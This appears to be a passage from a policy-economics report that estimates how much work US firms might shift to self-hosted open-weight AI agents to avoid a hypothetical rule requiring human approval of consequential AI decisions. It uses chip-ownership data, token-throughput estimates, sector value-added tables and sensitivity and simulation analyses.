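Multiplying v, f, u and n can give a total that is far too high even when each factor looks reasonable. In a rich country, comparing the total with the informal economy will seldom reveal the mistake. Two tighter checks are to compare it with how much people already run models on their own machines and with how much work privately owned hardware could do.

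### How much people use open-weight models

The best academic evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to companies hosting AI models. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that closed models handled 80% of its tokens on average and earned over 95% of the revenue. The data run from May to September 2025, according to Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* Customers paid on average $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones.

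OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market. Nagle told Eastwood that its users are more willing than most to use open models, because the service is meant to let people switch between models. So open models probably had less than 20% of the whole market in 2025.

Open-weight models' share of use has since grown very quickly. At Vercel, which runs a similar gateway for software developers, their share of tokens rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026). That August, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter were also open-weight.

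Spending has shifted toward open-weight models much less than token volume has. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) puts their share of spending under 4% in June, and its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* puts it at nearly 9% in July. DeepSeek accounts for much of the open-weight growth. It had under 1% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in April, and by July its V4 Flash model alone had nearly a fifth. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers was running an open-weight model in production in June.

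Vercel sells the gateway and counts only its own customers, so its figures are weak evidence about anyone else. Other widely quoted figures have similar problems. Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source AI, surveyed more than 950 developers and found that 79% used open models but only 51% had deployed one in production. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) quotes an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that three providers have about 88% of US enterprises' production use. The article's author works for Reflection, which develops open models, and uses the figure to argue that the market is too concentrated.

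These figures don't necessarily conflict, because they cover different customers at different times. They also count plenty of activity that isn't work. *State of AI*, by staff at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that creative roleplay was unexpectedly popular on OpenRouter.

### Why none of this measures self-hosting

People who use an open-weight model through a gateway rent it from a hosting company, so Vercel's 56% is a very poor estimate of the self-hosted share.

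Usage logs also undercount, because a model running on a private workstation doesn't send its tokens through a gateway that would record them. Nagle and Yue say this makes complete measurement of open-model use nearly impossible, and that their data cover only a priced, non-local part of it.

Internet scans give a somewhat closer measure of present use. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) searched the public internet daily for a year for servers running Ollama, a free program for running models locally. They found 10,473 on the first day, in February 2025, and 16,059 on the last, with 152,137 addresses seen over the whole year. A security company's scan, SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, found 175,108 over 293 days.

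The estimate should use the daily count because about a quarter of the addresses in the year-long scan appeared on only one day, half appeared on five days or fewer, and a machine whose address changes can appear more than once. Many of the servers also aren't self-hosted. Xu and colleagues could classify the operator of fewer than half of the addresses, and 57% of the classified addresses belonged to cloud or hosting companies. SentinelLABS put home and telecom networks at 32% or 56% of hosts, depending on the classification.

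More importantly, a scan finds only servers that accept connections from the internet, usually because someone configured them that way without adding protection. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. The count of 16,059 therefore misses nearly all private self-hosted machines. It also includes rented machines, which shouldn't count as self-hosting.

If every visible server produced 2.5 million tokens a day, as a good laptop would if it ran nonstop, together they would produce 40 billion. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites an estimate that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens a second, or 430 trillion a day. Most of those are input tokens. At 25 input tokens per output token, a typical ratio for coding agents, the visible servers would produce about 0.2% of the world's output tokens. For self-hosting to reach 5%, unseen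 private machines would have to outnumber the visible servers by about 20 to one. That could easily be true, but nobody has the data to confirm it.

Low self-hosting today wouldn't prove that the expected share is low, because people currently have no delegation limit to avoid and renting is usually easier than owning. Present use is most informative about the first months of a limit, when operators have had little time to buy machines or learn to run them. An estimate for that period should be close to present use, unless the estimator can explain where the extra machines would come from.

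### Who owns the AI chips

Hardware is a firmer check because chip sales leave records. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

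Companies seldom publish how many chips they own, so Epoch AI infers it from chip sales. It first estimates how many chips each designer sold, mainly from the designers' revenue and average prices. Nvidia tells investors that roughly half of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest cloud customers, and financial analysts have estimated how that half divides among them. Epoch AI compares these estimates with each customer's capital spending and allows for bulk discounts. It estimates that the five companies own around 60% of the computing capacity of Nvidia's chips. Google and Amazon also design their own chips, and including those raises the five companies' share of all capacity to 71%.

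Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts each chip under the company that owns it, even when another company rents it, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any of the chips they use. Ownership is the right measure here because a customer who rents a chip isn't self-hosting.

Most of the other 29% belongs to organisations that officials could find, so it should not all be treated as private hardware that could run agents beyond a limit. The world's stock at the end of 2025 was about 20 million H100-equivalents, so 29% is 5.8 million. Epoch AI attributes about 850,000 of these to CoreWeave, a cloud company, 550,000 to the AI developer xAI and 400,000 to official Nvidia sales in China. Tesla reported another 120,000. Subtracting these four amounts leaves 3.9 million.

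Smugglers probably took between 300,000 and 1.6 million of the remainder to China in 2024 and 2025. There are at least dozens of smaller cloud companies, and they may own most of what is left. The rest includes government-backed national projects and the Chinese company Huawei's own chips. Ordinary firms, universities and individuals might therefore own about a million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the world's stock. This is a judgement, and anything from 2% to 10% seems possible.

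The five large companies could also break a limit on delegation themselves. Meta has no cloud business and owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than twice the assumed total for all the scattered owners. Any agents it ran in-house on those chips would be self-hosted by the definition used here, and it would have enough hardware to run them at scale. Since five companies are easy to inspect, it makes sense to estimate their compliance separately.

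### Gaming cards and personal computers

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers only dedicated AI chips from five designers. It leaves out gaming cards and personal computers, the hardware a small firm or freelancer would use.

AI Impacts, a research group, has estimated the computing capacity of all graphics processors at 3.95 × 10²¹ 32-bit operations a second, with a range of 1.40 × 10²¹ to 7.71 × 10²¹. The estimate is several years old and lists Google's TPU v4, which has since been replaced, among the chips then available. It also includes processors in data centres, so it overlaps a little with Epoch AI's total.

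Dividing this by the H100's 32-bit speed gives about 59 million H100-equivalents, three times Epoch AI's total for dedicated chips, but this overstates the capacity available for agents. An H100 runs about 30 times faster in 8-bit than in 32-bit arithmetic, while a gaming card gains far less. Most of the world's graphics processors also have too little memory to run a useful agent.

A better approach is to convert the capacity into a number of cards that can each run an agent. Nvidia's RTX 3090 has 24 GB of memory and performs about 36 trillion 32-bit operations a second, so the estimated capacity equals roughly 110 million of these cards. If 5% of the capacity is in cards with at least that much memory, the world has about 5.5 million usable cards. No survey supports the 5%, but small machines seem to be typical. Among the servers that SentinelLABS found, the most common model size was 8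 to 14 billion parameters, and the next two most common size ranges were smaller. The total could now be too low because it excludes high-memory laptops and cards sold since the estimate was made.

### How many tokens a year of work takes

Estimating how much work the available hardware could do requires knowing how many tokens an agent uses to do what a person does in a year. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference* calls this number poorly measured, and estimates of it differ by a factor of more than 30.

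Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates the tokens in a day's work in two ways. The first uses the speed of human thought, around 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The second uses software tests by the evaluation group METR, in which GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for a day's work. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) assumes 57.6 million output tokens a month for each digital employee, or 2.9 million per working day.

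The second method is closer to how agents work, because they repeat steps, check files and recover from mistakes. Three million tokens a day is a reasonable middle value, or 750 million over a working year of 250 days. Epoch AI calculates that Meta's staff used about 1 million output tokens each per day, but company data like these are less helpful because the employees were also doing their own work.

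### The ceiling for the United States

*Counting AGIs* estimates how many AI systems as capable as people the world could run by dividing the available computing capacity by what one system needs. The same division gives a ceiling for self-hosted agents:

agent working years = total capacity × share in scattered private hands × tokens per chip per year ÷ tokens per agent working year

For a single country, the result also has to be multiplied by that country's share of the scattered hardware.

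Epoch AI estimates that 3.4 million of Nvidia's recent chips, about 40% of world capacity, could generate 6 billion tokens a second running an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. This assumes 25,000 tokens of input per request, which is typical of coding agents. The chips equal about 8 million H100s, so each H100-equivalent would generate about 750 tokens a second.

That figure assumes racks of 72 linked chips serving many users at once. An eight-chip server in an office would be less efficient and often idle. If it reaches a third of the speed and is busy a third of the time, it produces about a tenth as much, or 2.4 billion tokens a year per H100-equivalent. A gaming card that can produce 2.5 million tokens in a full day of use, and is busy a third of the time, produces 0.3 billion a year.

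The table starts from 16 million H100-equivalents because Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 4 million of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running. The American shares are assumptions.

| Step | AI chips | Gaming cards |
|---|---|---|
| World stock | 16 million H100-equivalents | 110 million RTX 3090-equivalents |
| Share that scattered owners could use | 5% | 5% |
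| Share of those in the United States | 50% | 25% |
| Usable units in the United States | 400,000 | 1.4 million |
| Tokens per unit per year | 2.4 billion | 0.3 billion |
| Agent working years | 1.28 million | 0.56 million |

The total is about 1.8 million agent working years. The United States had 135 million full-time workers in 2024, so this equals 1.4% of their annual work. If pay is 60% of value added, as in the earlier ranges for f, the hardware could produce about 0.8% of the economy's value added.

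Suppose the formula gives a potential share of 3% of value added. That corresponds to 5% of paid work, or 6.75 million working years, nearly four times what the hardware could supply. If n is 0.2, the expected share is 0.6% of value added, or 1.35 million working years, which the hardware could supply.

Estimates from two personal blogs suggest that even this ceiling is too high. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* estimates 6.8 million AI workers worldwide, and Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, estimates about 8 million. The first figure is based on what customers pay AI companies, so it may reflect demand more than capacity. Epoch AI's estimate suggests the opposite. It finds that OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models could support 7 million workers, though its range runs from 400,000 to about 300 million. Applied to the 400,000 American units in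 the table, the first blog's ratio of workers to hardware gives about 170,000 working years and Epoch AI's gives 5.8 million. The table's 1.28 million lies between these results, but the wide gap between them shows how uncertain the estimate is.

### Varying the inputs

Each row below changes one input and keeps the others as they were.

| Change | Agent working years | Share of US value added |
|---|---|---|
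| None | 1.8 million | 0.8% |
| 240,000 tokens per day of work | 23 million | 10% |
| 8 million tokens per day of work | 0.7 million | 0.3% |
| Short requests (8,000 tokens of input) | 4.8 million | 2.1% |
| Very long requests (128,000 tokens of input) | 0.7 million | 0.3% |
| Scattered owners have 2% of AI chips | 1.1 million | 0.5% |
| Scattered owners have 10% of AI chips | 3.1 million | 1.4% |
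| 10% of gaming capacity has enough memory | 2.4 million | 1.1% |
| All machines run day and night | 5.5 million | 2.5% |
| AI-chip capacity grows 3.4 times | 4.9 million | 2.2% |

The estimate depends most on the number of tokens needed per day of work. The 10% in the second row is not credible for agents, because it assumes they need no more tokens than a person has thoughts. The figure in the row for very long requests is too high because it accounts for the slowdown only on AI chips, and gaming cards would slow down too.

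The last row is the fairest comparison with values of f for December 2026, because the chip data are a year older. Epoch AI expects the world's capacity for running models to grow by a factor of about 3.4 a year. Scattered owners' capacity may not have grown as fast, since the five largest companies' share was rising through 2025. A ceiling between 0.8% and 2.2% of value added therefore seems reasonable for the United States at the end of 2026.

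### When hardware limits the estimate

Lack of hardware would rarely stop a single firm, and becomes a limit only when many firms want machines at once. By the same assumptions, a server with eight H100s does about 26 working years' worth of work each year. Its chips cost $160,000 or more, much less than the pay of 26 employees. A freelancer with one gaming card gets 0.4 of a working year if the card is busy a third of the time, and 1.2 if it runs constantly.

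The expected share of 0.6% fits under the 0.8% ceiling only if the hardware belongs to people willing to break the limit. If willing and unwilling operators own the same amount of hardware on average and n is 0.2, four-fifths of it is unavailable for unlawful work, and the ceiling for that work falls to about 0.16%. Many gaming cards also belong to people who have no suitable work to give an agent.

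Operators can correct this mismatch by buying machines, but that takes time. Hardware should therefore constrain self-hosting most in the first year of a strict limit, except at firms already running their own agents. It also constrains long projects, because an agent with 128,000 tokens in its context gets about a twelfth as much work from an AI chip as one that needs 25,000. It affects routine tasks with short inputs much less.

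Chip prices could tighten or loosen the hardware limit. Epoch AI found signs that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, much faster than supply, which would make private hardware more expensive. However, a strict delegation limit would cut lawful demand, and cloud companies with idle chips might then sell some of them. An authority that wanted hardware to remain a constraint would have to monitor those sales.

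If the expected share exceeds the ceiling, the estimator should instead report the ceiling and the number of tokens per working year used to calculate it. If a quick signature is enough to satisfy the approval rule, the expected share will usually be too low for hardware to make a difference.

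## A worked estimate for the United States

Suppose Congress required a person to review and approve every consequential decision a business makes with AI before the decision takes effect. The rule covers hiring, dismissal, lending, insurance, home rentals, medical treatment and contracts above a set value. The reviewer must look at the facts and have the authority to change the outcome, but AI may still do all the preparation. Companies that sell online AI must record who approved each decision, which gives a firm that wants to skip the review a reason to run its own agent. The rule applies to small firms but not to government agencies. It has been in force for two years, and officials enforce it mainly by responding to complaints.

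With central values for every input, the potential share is about 0.35% of GDP, or $110 billion a year, and the expected share is about 0.03%, or $10 billion a year. These totals are illustrative because the values of f, u and n are judgements based on the ranges set earlier. The value-added figures are official or derived from official data.

The dollar amounts measure what businesses would otherwise pay people to make the decisions, not how much money the decisions move, which could be far more. For example, a loan officer may take an hour to approve a $300,000 mortgage.

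### Value added by sector

US GDP was $31,098 billion at an annual rate in the third quarter of 2025 (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026). That quarter is a convenient base because the agency published value added by industry alongside its GDP figures. The agency has since stopped attaching tables to its GDP releases and directs users to its online database (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income*, 2026).

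| Sector | Value added, $ billion a year | v |
|---|---|---|
| Trade, transport, utilities, hospitality and other services | 7,469 | 24.0% |
| Farming, mining, construction and manufacturing | 4,940 | 15.9% |
| Real estate and rental | 4,263 | 13.7% |
| Professional and business services | 4,068 | 13.1% |
| Government | 3,469 | 11.2% |
| Private education and health care | 2,741 | 8.8% |
| Finance and insurance | 2,469 | 7.9% |
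| Information | 1,679 | 5.4% |
| Total | 31,098 | 100% |

FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* (2026), from the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, put finance and insurance at $2,442 billion for 2025. That was 7.9% of the year's GDP, and the table applies the same percentage to the quarter. For the information sector, the table uses the 5.4% share from the second quarter of 2024, given in the Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry, value added, in current dollars* (2025). The first row is the remainder after subtracting all the others. Its 24.0% share is close to the 23.6% that the same industries had in 2024, so the two approximations can't be far wrong.

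The real estate figure, also from FRED, is very large. Most of it is rent, including the rent that the national accounts treat homeowners as paying themselves. An agent can't produce any of that, so giving this sector the same f as an office would add a lot of output to the estimate that no software could take over.

### Setting f

Under this rule, *f* is the product of two percentages, *a* and *d*. The first, *a*, is the percentage of a sector's value added that self-hosted agents could produce if nothing restricted them. The second, *d*, is the percentage of that work that consists of making the listed decisions. Each cell in the table below has a low, a central and a high value.

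| Sector | a, % | d, % | f, % | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and business services | 7 / 14 / 22 | 5 / 10 / 25 | 0.35 / 1.4 / 5.5 | Half routine and half analytical work, with hardware that depends on firm size |
| Information | 7 / 14 / 21 | 5 / 10 / 25 | 0.35 / 1.4 / 5.3 | Routine, analytical and media work, mostly in firms that can buy servers |
| Finance and insurance | 9 / 18 / 27 | 10 / 20 / 40 | 0.9 / 3.6 / 10.8 | Computer work on servers, and many decisions on loans and claims |
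| Trade, transport, utilities, hospitality and other services | 2 / 4 / 8 | 5 / 10 / 25 | 0.1 / 0.4 / 2.0 | Mostly in person, so agents do only paperwork |
| Farming, mining, construction and manufacturing | 2 / 4 / 8 | 5 / 10 / 25 | 0.1 / 0.4 / 2.0 | Mostly physical, with some office and engineering work |
| Private education and health care | 2 / 4 / 8 | 5 / 10 / 25 | 0.1 / 0.4 / 2.0 | Mostly in person |
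| Real estate and rental | 0.5 / 1 / 2 | 5 / 10 / 25 | 0.03 / 0.1 / 0.5 | Mostly rent, with little paid work |
| Government | – | – | 0 | The rule covers only businesses |

The values of a are based on the earlier ranges for December 2026, which assume that pay makes up 60% of value added. National figures roughly support that assumption. In the third quarter of 2025, employees' pay and benefits were 50.7% of GDP, or 57.5% with the income of unincorporated businesses included. Real estate lowers this average. If a tenth of its value added is pay, the figure for the rest of the economy is about 65%. However, some of the business owners' income is a return on their equipment rather than their work.

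The evidence for the values of d is much weaker. In Anthropic's data on agents, 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible and about 27% had no apparent human involvement. Decisions probably make up a larger share of the work's value than of its actions, because businesses usually pay more for judgement than for looking things up. A central value of 10% is therefore plausible, but lawmakers could easily double it by adding routine pricing to the list.

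### Setting u and n

| Sector | u | n | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and business services | 0.35 / 0.60 / 0.85 | 0.02 / 0.10 / 0.30 | Between legal work and bookkeeping; clients seldom see who decided |
| Information | 0.70 / 0.80 / 0.95 | 0.02 / 0.10 / 0.30 | Few licences, and much of the work stays inside the firm |
| Finance and insurance | 0.05 / 0.20 / 0.40 | 0.02 / 0.05 / 0.15 | Supervisors can ask how a firm reached a decision, and the firm could lose its licence |
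| Trade, transport, utilities, hospitality and other services | 0.30 / 0.60 / 0.85 | 0.02 / 0.10 / 0.30 | Platforms see online sales but few internal decisions |
| Farming, mining, construction and manufacturing | 0.50 / 0.70 / 0.85 | 0.02 / 0.10 / 0.30 | Inspectors examine the product or site more than the decision |
| Private education and health care | 0.20 / 0.40 / 0.60 | 0.02 / 0.05 / 0.20 | Insurers and pharmacies question treatment, and staff have licences to lose |
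| Real estate and rental | 0.50 / 0.70 / 0.90 | 0.02 / 0.10 / 0.30 | Rejected tenants can complain but rarely know who rejected them |

Like the rejected tenant, people who lose a job or a loan have a reason to complain, but they usually can't tell whether a manager read the file. A complaint helps only if officials then ask the firm for evidence of the review, so the values of u are based on complaints being a weak check.

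The central n of 0.10 depends on the record-keeping duty. Without it, a firm could skip the review as easily with a rented model as with a self-hosted one, since the provider can't tell whether anyone read the recommendation. Most breaches would then happen on rented models and belong on a separate line, so n for self-hosted agents could be close to its low value even if many firms ignored the rule.

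### The result

The central calculation for professional and business services starts with $4,068 billion of value added. Multiplying by an f of 1.4% gives $57 billion of work that agents could do and that the rule covers. Of this, $34 billion reaches its user without an outside check, and operators would move $3.4 billion of that beyond the limit. The next table repeats the calculation for the other sectors, in billions of dollars a year.

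| Sector | Potential: low | central | high | Expected: low | central | high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and business services | 5.0 | 34.2 | 190 | 0.1 | 3.4 | 57 |
| Information | 4.1 | 18.8 | 84 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 25 |
| Trade, transport, utilities, hospitality and other services | 2.2 | 17.9 | 127 | under 0.1 | 1.8 | 38 |
| Finance and insurance | 1.1 | 17.7 | 106 | under 0.1 | 0.9 | 16 |
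| Farming, mining, construction and manufacturing | 2.5 | 13.8 | 84 | under 0.1 | 1.4 | 25 |
| Private education and health care | 0.5 | 4.4 | 33 | under 0.1 | 0.2 | 7 |
| Real estate and rental | 0.5 | 3.0 | 19 | under 0.1 | 0.3 | 6 |
| Total | 16 | 110 | 643 | 0.3 | 9.9 | 174 |
| Share of GDP | 0.05% | 0.35% | 2.1% | 0.001% | 0.03% | 0.56% |

Professional and business services account for about a third of the expected total, although they produce only 13% of GDP. Finance has the highest f of any sector, but it contributes less than a tenth because its supervisors can see so much of its activity. The largest sector by value added, which includes shops, road freight and restaurants, contributes less than a fifth.

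The low and high columns set every input to its worst or best value at the same time, so they are outer limits rather than a likely range.

### Professional services by firm size

Professional, scientific and technical firms, which make up most of the professional and business services row, had $2,523 billion of value added. Using one set of central values for the whole group gives an expected $2.1 billion. The table splits the group using the earlier size shares and hardware assumptions, a u of 0.6 and a d of 10%, and shows the results under two opposite assumptions about n.

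| Employees | Share of value added | f, % | n, small firms more willing | Expected, $ billion | n, large firms more willing | Expected, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 19% | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 20–499 | 29% | 1.25 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| 500 or more | 52% | 1.8 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Total | 100% | | | 1.7 | | 3.5 |

Small firms might be more willing than large ones to exceed the limits on delegation, because fewer people would have to keep the secret. But in a firm of three, the owner often makes the decision already, so the firm complies without trying. A large firm makes thousands of similar decisions, and reviewing them all costs more, which gives it a stronger reason to let the agent decide. Neither argument is clearly better, and one gives a figure for the group twice as high as the other.

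The national total changes much less, from $9.9 billion to $9.4 billion or $11.2 billion. So the split is worth the effort for questions about professional firms or an exemption. In the version with more willing small firms, exempting those with fewer than 20 employees would remove only $0.4 billion. For a national estimate, the time would be better spent on n for large firms.

### Which input matters most

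In the next table, one input at a time moves from its low to its high value in every sector, while the others stay at their central values.

| Input | Expected total at low value, $ billion | Expected total at high value, $ billion | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| n, willingness to break the rule | 2.2 | 29.9 | 13.6 |
| d, decisions on the list | 4.9 | 24.3 | 4.9 |
| a, what self-hosted agents can do | 4.9 | 16.9 | 3.4 |
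| u, work without an outside check | 6.1 | 13.8 | 2.3 |

The willingness to break the rule matters most by a wide margin. The legal definition of a consequential decision is second. Lawmakers control that definition, and an estimator can read it once they publish it. a ranks only third, although most public argument about open-weight models concerns it.

Errors in v barely change the estimate. The agency's annual revision in September 2026 raised value added in finance and insurance for the third quarter of 2025 to $2,751 billion, according to *Value Added by Industry* (2026) from ALFRED, an archive of past versions of such data. That is more than 10% above the figure used here, but it would add only about $0.1 billion to the expected total.

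This test can mislead when an input's range is a guess. The range for n runs from 0.02 to 0.30 because New York's experience with its hiring law is consistent with almost any value in between. Better evidence could quickly narrow that range, and d or a would then rank first.

### Simulating the range

A simulation estimates how likely the totals between the two outer limits are. An ordinary spreadsheet can run one:

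1. Treat the low and high values of each input as points that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below and a 5% chance of exceeding.
2. Draw a random value for each input.
3. Multiply the values for each sector, add up the sectors and record the total.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the totals. The 500th and the 9,500th mark the ends of a 90% range.

Drawing each input separately in the second step is a problem because a high n will usually come with middling values of everything else, and the errors will partly cancel. Real inputs are more likely to be wrong in the same direction. Better agents would raise a, and would also raise n by making it more tempting to skip the review. Professionals who trust an agent's work are more likely to sign it unread, which raises u. Weak enforcement would raise both u and n.

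Logarithms show how much this matters without running the simulation. Taking the natural logarithm of the last column of the sensitivity table gives a spread, s, for each input: 2.61 for n, 1.59 for d, 1.23 for a and 0.82 for u. If the inputs are independent and their logarithms follow a bell curve, the spread of the total is

√(2.61² + 1.59² + 1.23² + 0.82²) = 3.40

The top of the 90% range is then about 30 (e^3.40) times the bottom. If the inputs always move together, the spreads add to 6.25, and the top is about 520 times the bottom. If every pair of inputs has a correlation of ρ, between 0 and 1, the square of the total spread is the sum of the squared spreads plus 2ρ times the sum of the products of each pair of spreads.

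| Assumption about the four inputs | 90% range for the expected total, $ billion | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.4–42 | 30 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between each pair | 0.6–95 | 150 |
| Always move together | 0.3–175 | 520 |

All three ranges centre on about $7.7 billion instead of $9.9 billion, because most of the central values are a little above the middle of their ranges on a logarithmic scale. The last row nearly matches the outer limits, as expected.

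The calculation above also assumes that if agents turn out better than expected in law, they do so in retail too, because the same models and the same enforcement budget affect every sector. Drawing every input and every sector's values separately would shrink the range to roughly sevenfold, but that narrower range would understate the uncertainty.

To build in a correlation of 0.5, the spreadsheet can draw one shared random number for each run and another for each input, both from a standard bell curve. For each input, it adds the shared number to the input's own and divides by √2. A result of −1.645 corresponds to the input's low value and +1.645 to its high value, with values in between spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. Nobody has measured the true correlation, so the estimator should report the range for at least two values, and 0.5 seems a more sensible starting point than zero.

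Some inputs could also move in opposite directions. A visible surge in agent use might lead officials to inspect more firms, lowering n as a rises. This would narrow the range, but probably only after a delay.

### The informal-economy and hardware checks

EY put the US informal economy at 5.0% of GDP in 2023, and Medina and Schneider put it at 7.0% in 2015. The expected share of 0.03% is less than a hundredth of either figure, and even the high case of 0.56% is about a ninth of EY's. A gap this large is plausible because the rule affects only a small part of what agents do, and a firm can comply by having someone read a file.

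The hardware check is more useful. The central estimate, an expected share of 0.03%, is equivalent to about 71,000 full-time working years. By the earlier estimate, scattered private hardware in the United States could supply between 1.8 million and 4.9 million. If only about 9% of owners are willing to break the rule, which is the average n across the unchecked work, the supply falls to between 160,000 and 440,000, which is still enough for the central estimate.

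The work fits on the willing owners' machines only if firms use them for the decision alone. In most sectors, the central value of d is 10%, so an agent does about nine hours of lawful preparation for each hour of deciding. A firm might prefer to run both privately, because a provider that had seen the preparation could notice that no approval followed. Running both would take about 680,000 working years, more than those machines could supply. Some firms would have to buy hardware, and until they did, the expected total could be well below $9.9 billion.

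In the high case, just making the decisions would take about 1.3 million working years. Willing owners, now about 27% of the total, could supply between 490,000 and 1.3 million working years with existing machines. The high case is therefore barely possible, and it would be impossible if firms also moved the preparation.

### A stricter rule and a shorter capability lag

Suppose Congress instead required a person to review everything an agent produces before anyone uses it. The rule would cover all of the agents' work, so d would rise from 10% or 20% to 100%. Complying would also take much more time, since reading every document could cancel most of the time the agent saves. The calculation below therefore doubles the central values of n, to 0.20 in most sectors and 0.10 in finance, education and health care.

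If models that fit on one graphics card became as good as the ones servers can run now, the capability lag for ordinary machines would fall from about ten months to between four and seven. The value of a would rise from 14% to 18% in professional and business services and from 4% to 5.5% in the three mostly in-person sectors. It would stay the same in information and finance, where most firms can already afford servers, and in real estate.

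| Rule and lag | Potential, $ billion | Expected, $ billion | Expected share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of listed decisions, current lag | 110 | 9.9 | 0.03% |
| Approval of listed decisions, shorter lag | 133 | 12 | 0.04% |
| Review of all agents' work, current lag | 1,010 | 189 | 0.61% |
| Review of all agents' work, shorter lag | 1,243 | 234 | 0.75% |

The stricter rule multiplies the expected total by 19, while the shorter lag increases it by only about a quarter. So anyone forecasting evasion should spend more time on the text of the rule than on the next open-weight release. The lag matters more for a design studio, because the best agents' success rate on the Remote Labor Index more than doubled in about three months.

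The hardware check lowers the estimate for the stricter rule. Producing the expected $189 billion would take almost 1.4 million working years. With an average n of 0.19, willing owners' machines could supply only about 340,000 to 920,000, worth roughly $45 billion to $130 billion, which is the range to report for the first year or so. The $189 billion becomes possible only after firms have bought more machines, which they would have good reason to do under a rule this costly. A shorter lag wouldn't raise the hardware limit, because better models don't increase the number of chips available.

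### Common errors and their signs

| Error | Sign | Effect on the central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the potential share as the expected share | The total stays the same whatever the penalty for breaking the rule | $110 billion instead of $9.9 billion |
| Exceeding what the hardware could support | The implied working years exceed the machines' capacity | None here, but the stricter rule's $189 billion fails this test |
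| Applying one tax figure to every sector | The n column has the same number in every row | $60 billion with an n of 0.55 throughout |
| Counting output twice | The sectors add up to more than GDP | About $17 billion if sales replace value added |

The first error is easy to make in a headline, because the potential share measures what agents could do, which is a simpler question. An estimator can check for the second error by converting the total into working years, at about 2.25 million for each 1% of GDP.

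The tax error usually comes from using the 55% misreporting rate for self-employed income, which is far too high for a bank or a hospital with hundreds of employees.

Double counting can be harder to spot. The Bureau of Economic Analysis put total gross output, which is close to total sales, at $53.5 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, or 1.7 times GDP. An estimator who used sales instead of value added for only one sector might not notice, because the total would still look reasonable. The overstatement is largest in goods production, where gross output was 2.3 times value added, compared with 1.5 times in professional and business services. Adding public schools to the education row also counts them twice, because the national accounts already include them under government.

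Mixing figures from before and after an annual revision can also make the shares add up to more or less than 100%. The September 2026 revision raised the figure for finance but apparently lowered the one for professional and business services. FRED now lists professional and business services at $3,944 billion for 2025, below the $3,994 billion average for the year's first three quarters in the January tables, even though the sector was growing.

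### What should change the estimate

Evidence about n should change the estimate most. Suppose officials in California or Colorado, whose laws on automated decisions apply from 2027, drew a random sample of 500 covered decisions and found that nobody had reviewed 150 of them. An n of 0.30 would then be reasonable for similar decisions, and using it in every sector would raise the expected total to about $33 billion. The officials would also have to ask where the AI ran, because the total excludes breaches on rented models. A count of complaints or fines would be much less informative, as New York's first two years showed.

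The published list of decisions would settle much of the uncertainty about d. Outside finance, each percentage point of d is worth about $0.9 billion. If regulators then exempted low-value decisions or accepted one approval for a whole batch, both d and n should fall.

The most useful evidence for estimating *a* would be a test of whole jobs done by models small enough to run on one graphics card. A higher score on a chat benchmark should change the estimate little. If a model that size completed twice as many office tasks to a standard that clients accept, *a* should roughly double for small firms. Epoch AI's tests of its own staff's tasks are a good template for such a study.

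If signers caught 90% of the errors a regulator had planted in their documents, that would support the low values of u for law and health care. Officials could also require firms to keep evidence of each review and show it to an outside auditor, which would lower u in every sector, including information, where outsiders now see very little.

Sales of servers and high-memory graphics cards to ordinary firms would matter mainly under the stricter rule. A sharp rise in these sales soon after such a rule took effect would be a reason to raise the estimate from the hardware-limited figure towards the full $189 billion. Many firms would also buy machines for lawful work, so the estimator should compare their purchases with those of similar firms in a country without the rule.
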